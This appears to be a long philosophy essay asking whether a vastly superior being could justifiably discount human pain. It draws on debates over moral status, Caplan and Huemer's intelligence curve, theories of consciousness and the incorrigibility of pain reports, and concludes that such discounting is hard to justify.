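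McMahan uses the term supra-persons for beings whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save about a thousand others. McMahan finds it plausible that it could then be permissible to kill one person to save 900 or 950 supra-persons, but that killing one supra-person would require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

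These figures are only illustrations, but they make a supra-person's life count for just 1.05 to 2 human lives, despite the enormous gap in capacity. Part of this difference might have nothing to do with status, because McMahan also supposes that supra-persons would live longer and be capable of greater well-being, so they would lose more by dying.

McMahan is closer to Singer on pain itself. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* quotes him as saying that killing a cow is less seriously wrong than killing a person, but that it is less intuitive to think a cow's physical suffering matters less in itself than the same suffering in a person. Singer likewise says that "pain is pain" but denies that killing a chicken is as bad as killing a human.

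There is a good reason to treat killing and pain differently. Death takes away a being's future, and how much it loses depends on what it could have done with that future and perhaps on whether it had any plans, whereas a crushed hand hurts now. A person with a crushed hand may suffer more than a cow with a similar injury because the person also worries about losing a job, but that worry is additional suffering and doesn't make the same pain count for more. Evidence about killing therefore doesn't settle the question about pain, or vice versa. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* found that people give animals weaker protection than humans against being killed, but someone could do this and still think that a dog's toothache was as bad as a person's.

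Agar also thinks it is permissible to do painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for serious human diseases, as long as we minimize the suffering and don't inflict it for frivolous reasons. If post-persons existed, they might be entitled to experiment on us, and we would be ideal subjects because we would be closely related to them. Agar adds that if research on monkeys led to an expensive treatment for Parkinson's disease, we would consider giving it to monkeys only after treating all the human patients adequately. By the same reasoning, the judge could take the painkiller, and might even have been allowed to crush the hand to test it.

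All of this could be true even if the monkey's pain is as bad as ours, because causing it may be easier to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that full moral status usually includes a very stringent presumption against directly causing a being to suffer, and a being could lack this protection even if its suffering were as bad as anyone's. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also focuses on protection. He allows that we might have less immunity to permissible harm if superior beings existed, but argues that this needn't make the overall distribution of immunity worse. Kagan, by contrast, discounts the suffering itself.

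These views have different consequences for a judge standing beside the press with nothing else to do. If our lower status only makes it easier to justify killing or hurting us, the judge has as strong a reason to lift the press as if another judge were trapped there. If our status makes our pain count for less, the reason is weaker. But lifting the press takes almost no effort, so the judge should still do it unless our pain counts for almost nothing.

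### Whether superior beings would demote us

Agar considers two possible reasons why nobody may experiment on a person against their will merely to benefit other people. The first is that the person can reason about what to do. If that is the reason, the arrival of post-persons would change nothing, because we could still reason. The second is that nobody involved has a higher status than the person, in which case the arrival of post-persons would be enough to demote us. Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits how we already treat beings below us, such as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys.

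Agar infers from our treatment of animals that post-persons would make us worse off overall. Douglas objects that humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes post-persons would always treat us as morality allows. To learn anything from the monkeys, we would have to know how they would fare if humans always treated them justly, and how much morality would require us to compensate them.

Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, gives another argument that we would lose status. Suppose that nothing ranks above full moral status, and that post-persons exist. By definition they rank above us, so we can have only partial status. The argument is valid, but someone who thinks that nothing can rank above persons has no reason to accept that there could be post-persons. Terrill adds that our capacities would be rudimentary compared with those of post-persons.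 But the arrival of better reasoners wouldn't make people worse at reasoning, so if their ability to reason protected them from experiments before, it should still protect them afterward.

Sparrow warns that superior beings might decide that we can't really reason. This is more worrying, because the standard could rise while our abilities stayed the same. Buchanan had already feared that enhanced people would exclude the rest of us from their institutions, even though we had the same moral status. Gray explains this with Buchanan's comparison to card games, in which people who want to play bridge may leave out those who can manage only Go Fish, a simple children's game. Sparrow suggests that the ability to cooperate in this more complicated way might become the test of whether a being could reason and hold others to account at all. If we failed that test, we could lose the protection that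 Buchanan thinks persons have, but our pain would be just as bad.

Gray believes that superior beings would have a lower moral status than ours, because moral status depends on how vulnerable a being is to harm. In Gray's view, radically enhanced people would be less vulnerable because they could control their mental states, perhaps with implants that used light to stimulate particular brain cells. If a ship were sinking, they should board the lifeboats last, since they could face the icy water without fear or pain. Similarly, a superior being that could switch off its own pain would have no claim to the last painkiller.

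That seems right about the painkiller, but not because of anyone's status. If two people are injured and one is already under anaesthetic, we give the painkiller to the other without thinking the unconscious one has become less important. Gray's argument also doesn't apply to a judge that can't switch off its pain and is suffering as badly as the person in the press.

### Equality among those who can cooperate

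The political philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to decide who is equal without comparing anyone's feelings. For the purposes of political justice, people count as full and equal members of society if they have two moral powers. These are the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, which roughly means having and pursuing one's own idea of a worthwhile life. People use both to cooperate on fair terms.

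In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) think human dignity rests on our powers to reason morally and to pursue our own aims, not on qualities we share with shrimp. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle have both, and would then be a person with the same standing as us. They don't believe current systems have these powers.

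If they are right, the judge can't claim higher standing on the grounds that it feels more than we do. A person who could follow fair rules and plan a life would be its equal, just as people who feel things deeply don't get extra votes. Equals may still be treated differently. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think artificial persons might differ from us so much, for instance in what it takes for them to go on existing, that we would have to rethink what persons owe one another.

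But this kind of equality doesn't determine how much anyone's pain matters. People in the last stages of dementia may have neither of the moral powers, but a crushed hand can still hurt them terribly. An artificial person that felt nothing would be our equal in Rawls's sense, yet it would have no pain to consider. Superior beings might still do what Sparrow fears, by deciding that what we have is too crude to be a sense of justice.

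### Huemer's graph

The economist Bryan Caplan discounts pain itself. In a debate with the philosopher Michael Huemer, Caplan (2016) argued that even advocates of animal rights don't object to killing insects. He concluded that causing immense pain for a minor gain is sometimes acceptable, and that a creature's low intelligence helps make it so.

Huemer drew a graph of what he took Caplan's view to be, with intelligence along the bottom and the badness of a creature's pain up the side. The curve is nearly flat from insects to cows, rises by a factor of about a million between cows and typical humans, and then quickly becomes almost flat again.

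Caplan needs the steep rise because there are so many farm animals. If a cow's pain were only a thousand times less bad than a human's, the suffering of ten billion animals would be as bad as similar suffering in ten million people. If it were a million times less bad, the animals' suffering would be as bad as that of ten thousand people. Caplan needs the flat part above us because otherwise Einstein's pain would have been vastly worse than anyone else's, and aliens even smarter than Einstein could justifiably hurt us badly for minor amusement.

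Huemer finds it suspiciously convenient that the curve rises between all the animals we like to eat and us, then levels off before it would give anyone smarter more weight. He sees no explanation except bias. He compares Caplan to someone in the era of slavery who claims that people's well-being matters less the darker their skin is, with a sudden drop just past the shade of a suntanned European.

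Caplan, in *Yet Another Reply to Huemer on the Ethical Treatment of Animals*, agreed that the graph described his view. He said the comparison with skin colour fails because mental traits have a large effect on moral value and physical traits do not. He had tried to allow for his own bias and still thought that animals barely mattered. He found it self-evident that the well-being of creatures with human intelligence was much more important, and said that "the vast majority of creatures capable of comprehending the idea" did too.

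Caplan also suggested that he might not need the bends in the curve. The gap in intelligence between cows and humans may be so large that a straight line would give similar results. David Friedman commented on Huemer's post that there is no obvious scale for measuring the intelligence of different species. If we stretch the part of the scale between cows and humans, the curve's steep rise becomes gradual.

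Even if the badness of pain is proportional to intelligence, our pain might matter very little compared with the judge's. Suppose that a cow scores 1 for intelligence and a human scores a million. If the judge is as far above us as we are above cows, that could mean it scores about a million points more than we do, in which case its pain is about twice as bad as ours. It could also mean that its score is a million times ours, in which case its pain is a million times as bad, and our pain matters as little beside the judge's as a cow's does beside ours. Without an agreed scale of intelligence, we can't say which comparison is right.

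Caplan does not accept that a judge could be so far above us. When a reader thought he had agreed that a sufficiently intelligent creature could torture and kill us to avoid stubbing its toe, Caplan replied in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club Replies* that he had explicitly denied this by endorsing the graph. So he needs the curve to flatten above us, but the only reason he gives is that he finds the view as a whole intuitive.

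Caplan has also had to add an exception for babies. In 2021, he wrote that suffering matters much more in beings who will normally develop intelligence than in beings who never will. Huemer called this arbitrary. A superior being could use the same exception to protect its own young while dismissing adult humans who were much cleverer than those young.

Caplan also doubts that we can separate killing from hurting. He says that if it isn't wrong to kill a creature that wants to live, its well-being probably doesn't matter much. This would follow if killing were wrong only because well-being mattered and every creature lost the same amount by dying. But if a cow loses less by dying than a person does, killing the cow can be less wrong even if its pain is as important as ours.

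Suppose the judge draws its own graph. The curve stays flat from cows to humans, rises a millionfold between us and the judge, and then flattens so that no greater being can discount the judge's pain in the same way. Almost everything Caplan says in defence of his curve could also be said for this one. The judge finds it self-evident that its own kind matters more. It has tried to allow for bias. The difference between us is mental, not physical. It can even say that nearly every creature that understands the idea agrees, because it can dismiss any disagreement from us as a failure to understand.

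Huemer's own suggestion would allow a smaller discount. He thinks that pains can be more or less conscious, that a less conscious pain is less bad, and that less intelligent creatures may be less conscious in general. Caplan replies that a simple mind might concentrate harder on its pain, since clever minds often wander. Even Huemer doesn't think a human's pain could be a million times worse than a similar pain in a cow. To discount our pain that much, the judge would have to show that it was a million times less conscious than the judge's own, which is hard to believe of someone who can think of nothing but a crushed hand.

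We could also try to answer the judge by explaining why the curve should rise up to our level and then flatten. Buchanan offers such an explanation. He thinks that we can respond to reasons and cows can't, and that being better at it adds nothing. But he is explaining why it is wrong to manipulate or sacrifice us. Neither he nor Caplan explains why the pain of a throbbing hand should be a million times worse if its owner can follow an argument, even though it hurts no more.

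The simplest answer to the judge is Bentham and Singer's view that intelligence is irrelevant to how much pain matters. This view removes the support for the judge's curve, but also for Caplan's and for much of what people do to cows. Caplan says that if he came to think animals' pain was important, he would stop eating meat and wearing leather, and would even give up ice cream if he couldn't get dairy without cruelty.

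## Whether feeling as we know it is what matters

Bentham's question, "Can they suffer?", answers the judge only if suffering is what matters. The judge might reply that humans do have something they call suffering, which it has studied down to the last nerve cell, but that its own kind have something different, which humans lack, and that only this makes pain important. It would then be dismissing our suffering because we have the wrong sort of inner life, not because it is more intelligent or of higher rank.

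Such a claim is more plausible on some theories of consciousness than on others. Dualists think that consciousness is a basic ingredient of the world, like electric charge. Reductive materialists think it consists entirely of complex physical or functional properties. A functional property is one that a thing has because of the job it does. Being a clock is an example, since anything that keeps time is a clock, whether it contains springs or quartz. If consciousness is a complex property of either kind, we can ask how different it is from the properties most similar to it.

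### One of a family

In *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, Geoffrey Lee (2012) argues that reductive materialists should expect there to be many properties similar to consciousness and just as significant. (He is not the Andrew Lee who thinks that consciousness makes things matter.) Geoffrey Lee thinks that if reductive materialism is true, no complex property could mark a division in nature as deep as the one most of us imagine between conscious creatures and the rest.

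Suppose that lobsters are barely conscious, and that another community has a word very like our "conscious" that doesn't quite apply to lobsters. These people would agree with us that it is wrong to boil lobsters alive if lobsters feel conscious pain, but they would still boil them, because lobsters aren't conscious in their sense of the word. Intuitively, they have missed something important. But their word and ours stand for complex properties that differ only slightly, and Lee can't see how one could be much more significant than the other.

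Lee then considers larger differences. Perhaps human consciousness involves brain cells firing in step about forty times a second, which brings together information from different parts of the mind. An alien without brain cells might bring its information together in some other way. If consciousness requires this firing, the alien isn't conscious, but it has a state that does the same job in its life. Lee thinks this state could be as significant as consciousness, even if consciousness stands out from everything else that goes on in humans.

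His argument goes roughly like this:

- If reductive materialism is true, consciousness is a complex physical or functional property.
- We can't discover the complex nature of this property by attending to our own experience.
- How significant a complex property is depends on its nature, and perhaps on its physical surroundings.
- So a being that knows this nature from the outside is better placed than we are to judge how significant consciousness is.
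- From the outside, some other properties look just as significant.

To support the last step, Lee imagines super-intelligent scientists who are not conscious but know exactly how humans and the aliens work. He doubts that they would find anything special in the humans that the aliens lack. If he is right, a being that had never felt anything could know better than we do what consciousness is.

The philosopher John Hawthorne objects to judging a property's significance from the outside. He argues that truth too may be a complex property with others very similar to it, one of which we could call truth*. We care whether it is true that our hair is on fire, not whether it is true*, although an outsider might see little difference between the two. Lee replies that if a property's significance depends on its nature, it is hard to see how knowing that nature could fail to help us judge its significance.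 He admits that a full answer would have to examine each such concept in detail.

A more serious limit is that Lee mainly discusses significance in nature, which he ends up measuring by how much a property helps to explain. He admits that this isn't quite what he meant when he thought of consciousness as significant, because consciousness might have seemed just as significant if it had no effects. He largely leaves moral significance aside, but he points out that our usual reason for thinking an unfeeling being's "pain" isn't bad is that it is nothing like real pain. If the two turn out to be alike in every way that an outsider would find important, we lose that reason for caring only about real pain.

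Parfit would not have accepted this. In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), in a passage that Lee quotes, he imagines an insect or an extraterrestrial whose behaviour and nervous system we understand completely. It wriggles vigorously after what seems to be an injury. Parfit found it incredible that "it is in great pain" and "it is an insentient machine" could be just two descriptions of the same facts. He believed that these were different possibilities, and that it couldn't be an empty question whether a creature was "unconscious or in great pain".

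Parfit called other questions empty. If a machine scanned and destroyed your body and built a replica elsewhere, he thought you could know everything important about what happened without knowing whether the replica was you. Lee thinks reductive materialists should say something similar about the wriggling creature. His argument is explicitly about what follows if reductive materialism is true, so someone who is surer of Parfit's conviction could reject reductive materialism instead. But Lee warns that the conviction may come from imagining the difference from the inside, and a reductive materialist has reason to distrust what we learn that way.

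Anaesthetics still have a point, because a deeply anaesthetised patient, unlike Lee's alien, has neither consciousness nor anything else that plays the same role.

### Two minds that dismiss each other

We can call the property that makes humans conscious C. The judges lack C but have C*, which plays the same role through a different mechanism. When a press crushes a judge's limb, C* makes the judge think of little but the injury, seek help and dread presses afterwards. Humans and judges each have a word for what they find when they attend to their own pain, but the human word refers to C and the judges' word refers to C*.

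Suppose a press crushes a human hand and a judge's limb. The human says that the judge's agony doesn't matter because the judge isn't conscious, and the judge says in its own language that the human's agony doesn't matter because the human isn't conscious*. Both are right about which property the other lacks, but each still has to explain why its own property is the one that makes pain matter.

The judge might say that it knows C* from the inside and finds it obvious that agony involving C* is terrible, but the human can say the same about C. The judge can't claim that C* is a basic ingredient of the world, because reductive materialism rules that out for both properties, or that C* does more than C, because they do the same job. It could say that C* belongs to its own kind, but that relies on the sort of loyalty that Williams defended, and humans can be loyal to C.

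Knowing every physical fact doesn't help the judge either, because it puts the judge in much the same position as Lee's unfeeling scientists, who know all about both properties and see no reason to favor one over the other. The more the judge relies on this knowledge rather than on how its own pain feels, the less reason it has to dismiss ours.

So if Lee's argument extends to moral significance, neither we nor the judge can justify dismissing the other's pain. This does not prove that anyone's pain matters, because C and C* could be equally unimportant. But a judge that thinks its own agony gives others a reason to help would have to say the same about the agony of the person in the press.

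The judge could avoid this conclusion by showing that C* does far more in its life than C does in ours. But the judge would still have to explain why that difference made our pain unimportant.

### What "consciousness" refers to

Birch (2022) reaches a similar stand-off in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*. He starts from a principle he expects most people to accept: if a being consciously experiences what happens to its interests, those interests deserve higher priority than any interests of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. On this principle, it is very important to know which beings are conscious.

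Birch considers materialists who think that consciousness is physical even though we can't deduce facts about experience from physical facts alone. They have to say that many of our beliefs about consciousness are false, such as the belief that it can't be reduced to anything physical. So these beliefs can't connect the word "consciousness" to a physical property. We also can't rely on experts to settle what the word refers to, as we do with "arthritis", because textbooks on consciousness refer us back to our own experience. The only remaining connection is that we apply the word to some of our own states, and those states have some physical property in common.

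The word "feeling" could refer to at least two things. One is a functional property, which Birch calls F. It might consist in information becoming available to many parts of the mind at once. The other, N, is the arrangement of nerve cells that gives humans F. N probably depends on the neocortex, which only mammals have, so birds, octopuses and perhaps future robots might have F without N. Since F and N always occur together in humans, our use of the word doesn't settle which one it means. Birch takes this point from the philosopher David Papineau, who thinks there is no hidden answer to discover.

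Another philosopher, Peter Carruthers, compares the problem to working out what someone means by "that sort of neighbourhood". Suppose the places she describes this way are always both prosperous and free of guns. To find out what she means, we could show her a prosperous area full of guns in another country and see what she called it. But nobody can show us an octopus's mental state from the inside and ask whether it is the sort of thing we meant.

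Nicholas Shea suggests a way to settle what the phrase refers to. If she uses it to predict that someone will soon pick up the litter, and the prediction succeeds because the area is prosperous, then perhaps the phrase refers to prosperity. Birch doubts that this helps with consciousness. We can predict that people will tend to remember what they consciously see, but F and N explain this equally well, F at the level of the mind and N at the level of the brain.

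If Birch is right, more research may not tell us whether some animals are conscious. He describes a 2021 experiment in which Crook injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. They groomed the injured spot until a local anaesthetic took effect, and they came to avoid the chamber where they had been injured and prefer one where they had been given relief. Many animal welfare scientists would take this as evidence of pain. But if octopuses have F and not N, there may be no fact about whether they feel pain consciously.

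Birch then asks us to imagine a species of bird that evolves a human ability to reflect on its mind and on ethics. The birds invent a word for what they find in themselves. The word could refer either to F or to N*, the arrangement of cells that does the same job in their brains. They decide that only beings with N* count morally, and they give humans no higher priority than beings that are definitely unconscious.

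A superior judge could be in the same position as the bird. The person in the press is clearly conscious in our language, because humans have both F and N, but is a borderline case in the judge's language, because humans have F without N*. The judge's statement that humans aren't conscious* would then be neither true nor false, however much the judge knew about us.

Birch looks at four rules for dealing with such cases:

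- We may treat borderline beings either as conscious or as unconscious, as long as we are consistent.
- We must treat them as conscious whenever they might suffer.
- We must treat them as conscious whenever they might suffer, but the interests of definitely conscious beings always come first.
- We must treat them as conscious whenever they might suffer, but the interests of definitely conscious beings get some extra weight.

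He finds all four troubling. The first would let the judge decide once that only N* counts and then walk past every press. The second would require it to treat a human and another judge exactly alike, even though only the other judge was a definite case. The last two would let it favour its own kind just because of how their brains work. But under any rule except the first, a judge with nothing else to do would have to lift the press.

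### How we know that felt pain is special

Birch keeps the link between consciousness and ethics, and concedes that its unwelcome results don't show that materialism is false. Kammerer (2022) gives up the link in *Ethics without sentience*. He thinks consciousness is probably no more important than the unconscious states most like it. In his view, people rely on consciousness to settle which creatures have a high moral status, but disagree about what consciousness is. He compares this to people agreeing that they had to obey God's will while disagreeing about what God wanted.

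One of Kammerer's arguments is that if materialism is true, there is often no fact about whether a creature is conscious. If consciousness determined moral status, there would often be no fact about that either. He thinks that something so often indeterminate can't have the moral importance we give to consciousness.

In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung (2024) replies that materialists need to accept only moderate indeterminacy. He thinks our concept of consciousness may include general truths about how consciousness works, which narrow down what the word refers to. For example, people who report seeing something are usually conscious of it, and a machine that merely looks up its responses in a giant table isn't conscious. He thinks the concept may also include the idea that consciousness is not widely indeterminate.

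Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, answers with a story about identical twins, Elias and Ernest. They never appear together, and both introduce themselves to him as Bob. He is sure that Bob is one person, but this doesn't make the name refer to just one twin. In the same way, even though we are sure that "consciousness" refers to a single definite property, it may not.

He also thinks the general truths don't help, because those that most people share fit both the functional property and the neural one. The intuitions that would decide between these properties conflict with one another. Many people think that if the whole population of China imitated a brain by passing signals to one another, the system would not be conscious, which suggests that nerve cells are essential. But many also think they would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced their brain cells with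 silicon parts that did the same job, which suggests that nerve cells are not.

Kammerer's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but it also needs moral status to be determinate in most cases. Dung explains that people want this because, if there were no fact about a lobster's status, we would have to decide by convention whether we could boil it, which many moral realists would find unacceptable. But morality might leave such cases unsettled. The person in the press is clearly conscious in our sense of the word, so this argument threatens our confidence about lobsters and robots much more than our confidence about people.

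Kammerer's other argument is that we have less reason than we think to believe that felt pain is especially bad. When we attend to our own pain, this belief seems obviously true and more certain than most moral beliefs. But consciousness also seems to be non-physical and immediately known to us, and if materialism is true, these impressions are mistaken. If attending to our experience misleads us about what consciousness is, we should trust it less when it makes consciousness seem to have a special value. This doesn't show that felt pain is not especially bad.

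Dung points out that we are good at some kinds of introspection, such as telling pain from the smell of hot chocolate, even if we are wrong about the nature of both experiences. The judgement that pain is bad doesn't conflict with materialism, so he sees no reason to count it among our mistakes.

Kammerer gives three replies. First, great confidence is easier to damage than modest confidence. A single error in the Bible should shake someone who thinks every word of it is infallible, but not someone who thinks it contains some history. Second, he suggests that the badness of pain seemed so certain partly because we thought we knew our experiences immediately, and materialists say we are wrong about that. Third, he says the disputed judgement is that felt pain is not only bad but much worse than the most similar unfelt state. This resembles the mistakes materialists say we make about consciousness,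 because it too sets consciousness apart from everything else.

Kammerer accuses Dung of defending only the weaker claim that consciousness sometimes matters. He compares that claim to saying that men have rights, which is true but doesn't imply that men have rights women lack.

This distinction makes the argument less damaging to the person in the press than it first appears. By attending to my own agony, I may learn that it is bad, but not that an unfelt counterpart would be less bad, because I have never compared the two from the inside. Likewise, the judge may learn that agony involving C* is bad by having some, but not that agony involving C is harmless. So Kammerer's argument gives us some reason to be less sure that our pain matters, and more reason to doubt anyone who says that only their own kind of pain matters.

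According to Dung, critics of the usual view that consciousness is what matters look instead to things like strong preferences or psychological sophistication. Levy (2020), in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, thinks that mental states without phenomenal consciousness can contribute a lot to a being's moral standing. The person in the press would qualify for moral standing on any of these grounds, since they desperately want the press to lift and can explain why.

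Birch doubts that unconscious states are enough to make a being's interests matter. A simple learning program represents some outcomes as better than others, but few people think that this makes its interests important. Birch allows that a being's interests can matter even if nothing feels good or bad to it. He uses David Chalmers's example of a "philosophical Vulcan", named after the unemotional aliens in Star Trek. It sees, thinks and pursues its own projects, but takes no pleasure in success and isn't upset by failure. Birch thinks it would be wrong to destroy such a being for no reason. A judge like this could matter morally without having anything like our pain, but that wouldn't show that our pain didn't matter.

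### Is it a prejudice to favour consciousness?

Singer says that discounting the interests of animals is a prejudice like racism. Shelly Kagan replies that Singer has his own favoured group, because he counts the interests of beings that can feel and ignores those of beings that can't. If Kagan is right, Singer can't justify this preference to the judge any better than a racist can justify favouring his own race.

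Andrew Lee (2022) compares the two accusations in *Speciesism and Sentientism*. Both rest on Singer's principle that equal interests matter equally. Interests are equal if they make the same difference to how well someone's life goes. Speciesism violates this principle by giving human interests extra weight. Favouring consciousness violates it too if that means giving the interests of conscious beings more weight than the equal interests of unconscious ones.

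Andrew Lee thinks that this misdescribes what people mean when they say that consciousness matters. Almost everyone agrees that some animals, such as octopuses and orangutans, have interests because they can be better or worse off, but there is no such agreement about plants, corporations or anything else unconscious. So people who favour consciousness aren't giving less weight to the interests of unconscious things, because they can say that those things have no interests. On this view, which Lee defended at greater length in 2025, consciousness is what makes it possible for a life to go well or badly.

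The judge can use the same defence. It can agree that equal interests matter equally, but say that having interests requires C*. It would then think it is no more prejudiced against humans than we are against chairs.

Andrew Lee discusses someone similar to this judge, who thinks that only humans have interests. Lee thinks this person has much more to prove than someone who denies interests to unconscious things, because nearly everybody accepts that other animals can be better or worse off. That is a good answer among humans, but in a society of judges, nearly everybody might accept that humans can't be better or worse off. Such agreement helps show who has the burden of proof in a debate, but it can't settle a dispute between two communities that each agree among themselves.

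Geoffrey Lee's argument is more useful here. If C and C* play the same role, the judge has to explain why a creature that struggles, pleads and plans around its injuries has interests if it has C* but none if it has C, and we would have to explain the reverse. It seems more reasonable to say that either property is enough for having interests. Andrew Lee's claim about consciousness would then be too narrow, though he would still be right that chairs have no interests.

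### If consciousness is basic, physical or an illusion

If dualism is true, Parfit was right that the wriggling creature is either in pain or not, whatever words we use. It is also a fact that the person in the press is conscious, so a judge that says otherwise is wrong. The judge could make this mistake even if it knew every physical fact, because under dualism the physical facts leave out consciousness. It might be right about a creature that behaved as we do but felt nothing.

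Dualism wouldn't guarantee that our pain matters, however. Electric charge is a basic feature of the world too, and nobody thinks it matters morally. The judge could also have a second basic ingredient that we lack, perhaps something like Schwitzgebel's unknown property. The judge would then be right that we lack it, but would still have to show that nothing could matter without it.

If reductive materialism is true, whether the superior being is right that we lack feeling depends on which property it means by "feeling". If it means a functional property that we share, it is wrong, and it could find this out by studying our brains. If its word is indeterminate between that property and the machinery of its own brain, it is neither right nor wrong. If it means only the machinery, it is right, but on Geoffrey Lee's argument this gives it no reason to dismiss our pain.

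The judge's best hope under reductive materialism is that he is mistaken and C* does stand out from everything else, including C. He admits that a satisfactory answer would require a complete account of what happens in the brain during conscious experience, which nobody has. A superior judge might have one, but it would have to show that C* marks a difference important enough to make agony matter, not merely that C* is unusual.

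Illusionism is the view that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not. If it is true, the judge is right that we aren't phenomenally conscious, but the judge isn't either. If, in addition, only phenomenal consciousness could make pain matter, then the judge is also right that our pain doesn't matter, but the same is true of every creature's pain, including the judge's.

Most illusionists don't draw this conclusion. *Defending Sentientism* points out that Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett, two of the best-known, accept that people suffer but think suffering is different from what most people and many philosophers take it to be. An illusionist can say that pain matters because of the real states that we mistake for phenomenal ones, or because of how badly we want it to stop. Kammerer, himself an illusionist, thinks his arguments also count against giving those real states special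 importance. But even if he is right, the judge can't consistently dismiss the person in the press for lacking phenomenal consciousness while treating the pain in its own limb as a reason to ask for a painkiller.

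## Whether an outsider can overrule the sufferer

The judge might make a simpler claim than any about special kinds of feeling and say that the person in the press is not in pain at all. The person screams that the pain is unbearable, and the judge, having checked every nerve, replies that there is no pain. The judge could presumably detect lying or acting, so the question is whether someone who sincerely believes they are in agony could be wrong.

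Doctors normally take the patient's word about pain. SelfAwarePatterns' *The complex composition of pain* (2020) quotes guidance to respect a person's report of pain. But a rule about how to treat patients doesn't establish whether they can be mistaken.

### Pain and heat

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) argues that there is no difference between seeming to yourself to be in pain and being in pain. He contrasts pain with heat, which is the motion of molecules and which we detect through a sensation. Someone can have that sensation when nothing is hot, and a fire would be hot even if nobody felt it. But pain is the sensation itself, so anyone who has the sensation is in pain.

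Kripke imagines God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving, and making creatures feel it is a further step. Pain needs no further step, because creating the feeling already creates the pain. Kripke uses this to attack the theory that pain is identical to a physical event, such as the stimulation of nerve fibres called C-fibres. If it were, neither could exist without the other. Yet it seems that God could have made creatures who felt that stimulation as a tickle, or not at all, and Kripke thinks nobody has explained why this would seem possible if it weren't.

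We don't have to reject materialism to use the comparison with heat. A thermometer can show that a room that feels hot isn't hot, but no instrument could show that what feels exactly like agony isn't agony. If the judge has a theory that pain is a certain brain state, and someone who reports pain lacks that state, then either the theory is wrong or the person doesn't feel what they say they feel.

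The judge could still hold that the person has a false belief about how things feel, and Kripke's argument may not rule this out. Daniel Dennett reports in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978, collected in *Brainstorms*, 1981) that Kripke denied being committed to the view that anyone who believes they are in pain must be right.

### Believing that you are in pain

Philosophers call that view infallibility or incorrigibility. The materialist David Armstrong, who attacked it in 1963, took it to mean that a sincere report of one's own mental state cannot possibly be mistaken, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jackson (1973) sets out Armstrong's arguments and tries to answer them in *Is there a good argument against the incorrigibility thesis?*

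Armstrong's main argument is that a pain and the belief that one is in pain are distinct. Hume held that if two things are distinct, we can always conceive of one without the other. So the belief could occur without the pain, and it would then be false. Jackson agrees that the two are distinct, since a pain can throb and a belief can't, but he denies that distinct things can always exist without each other. A husband and his wife are two people, yet nobody can be a husband without having a wife. According to *Introspection and Distinctness*, Sydney Shoemaker rejected an earlier step in the argument by denying that beliefs about our mental states are distinct from those states.

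Armstrong also points out that I could be wrong about whether I was in pain even a fraction of a second ago. He finds it hard to believe that I couldn't also be wrong about whether I am in pain now. Jackson replies that a fraction of a second can make the difference between what is logically impossible and what is only very unlikely. It is logically impossible for a table to be brown and not brown now, but it is only very unlikely that a table which is brown now was some other colour a millionth of a second ago.

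Another philosopher, Don Locke, offers a more realistic case. In an initiation trick, a blindfolded man hears and smells a poker heating up and expects his tormentors to brand him. They press ice against his stomach, and he screams. Locke says that if the man died of fright at that moment, he would die believing he felt burning heat when he felt only cold.

Jackson answers that the ice might really produce a burning sensation for an instant, as dry ice does. If it doesn't, Jackson thinks the man believes that a red-hot poker is touching him and that red-hot pokers hurt, but hasn't concluded that he is in pain. The second answer is strained, because the man would probably say that it burned if asked. But even if Locke is right, the mistake depends on a trick and lasts a moment, so it gives little reason to doubt the pain of someone whose hand has been in a press for ten minutes.

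The judge would probably appeal to brain science. Suppose it has found one brain state in everyone who believes they are in pain, and another in everyone who is in pain. It then examines the person in the press and finds only the first. Jackson says this still wouldn't prove the belief false. Imagine a reliable mathematician who asserts one theorem and denies another, although the first implies the second. The mathematician's word would be good evidence for the first and against the second, but we would know that at least one of the two judgments was wrong. Similarly, if believing that you are in pain guarantees that you are, then at least one of the judge's correlations doesn't hold for this person.

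The judge also has to explain how it learned which brain state goes with pain. If it studied humans, it must have relied on what people said and did when they were hurt. It could then say that one person is mistaken about being in pain, but not that all humans are, because its theory depends on that evidence. If it studied only its own kind, it learned which state goes with pain in judges, and humans might feel pain through a different mechanism.

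Jackson claims only that nobody had found a decisive argument against infallibility. The person in the press doesn't need to be infallible. They might conceivably be wrong that they are in agony, but that possibility gives nobody a reason to think they are wrong.

Eric Schwitzgebel gives a more general reason for doubt in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, where he argues that we are "not simply fallible at the margins but broadly inept" at describing our current experience. For example, people aren't sure whether joy is an entirely bodily feeling, how much of their field of vision is clear at any moment, or whether thinking feels like anything beyond the images and emotions that come with it. These are serious mistakes, but they concern the details of an experience. Someone might likewise be unable to say whether their pain throbs or burns. It would be a much larger mistake to believe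 that you were in agony when you felt nothing unpleasant.

Schwitzgebel adds that extreme sceptical doubts, such as whether an evil demon is deceiving us, threaten our knowledge of our own experience as well as of the outside world. But these doubts don't help the judge much, because they would also threaten its belief that there is a press.

### Curare and morphine

Dennett writes that in the 1940s some doctors mistook the poison curare for a general anaesthetic. Curare paralyses the muscles but doesn't reduce pain, so the patients lay still during major surgery and complained bitterly afterwards that they had felt every stroke of the scalpel. The doctors didn't believe them, perhaps partly because most were infants and small children. Eventually a doctor took curare himself as a test, and his colleagues believed him.

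The superior judge wouldn't mistake paralysis for anaesthesia, and in one kind of case it might know better than the patient. Dennett imagines adding a drug to the curare that later erases all memory of the operation. The patients would wake up and sincerely say they had felt nothing, and a judge that had watched their brains could correct them. But it would be correcting only their memory, because during the operation they would have known they were in pain.

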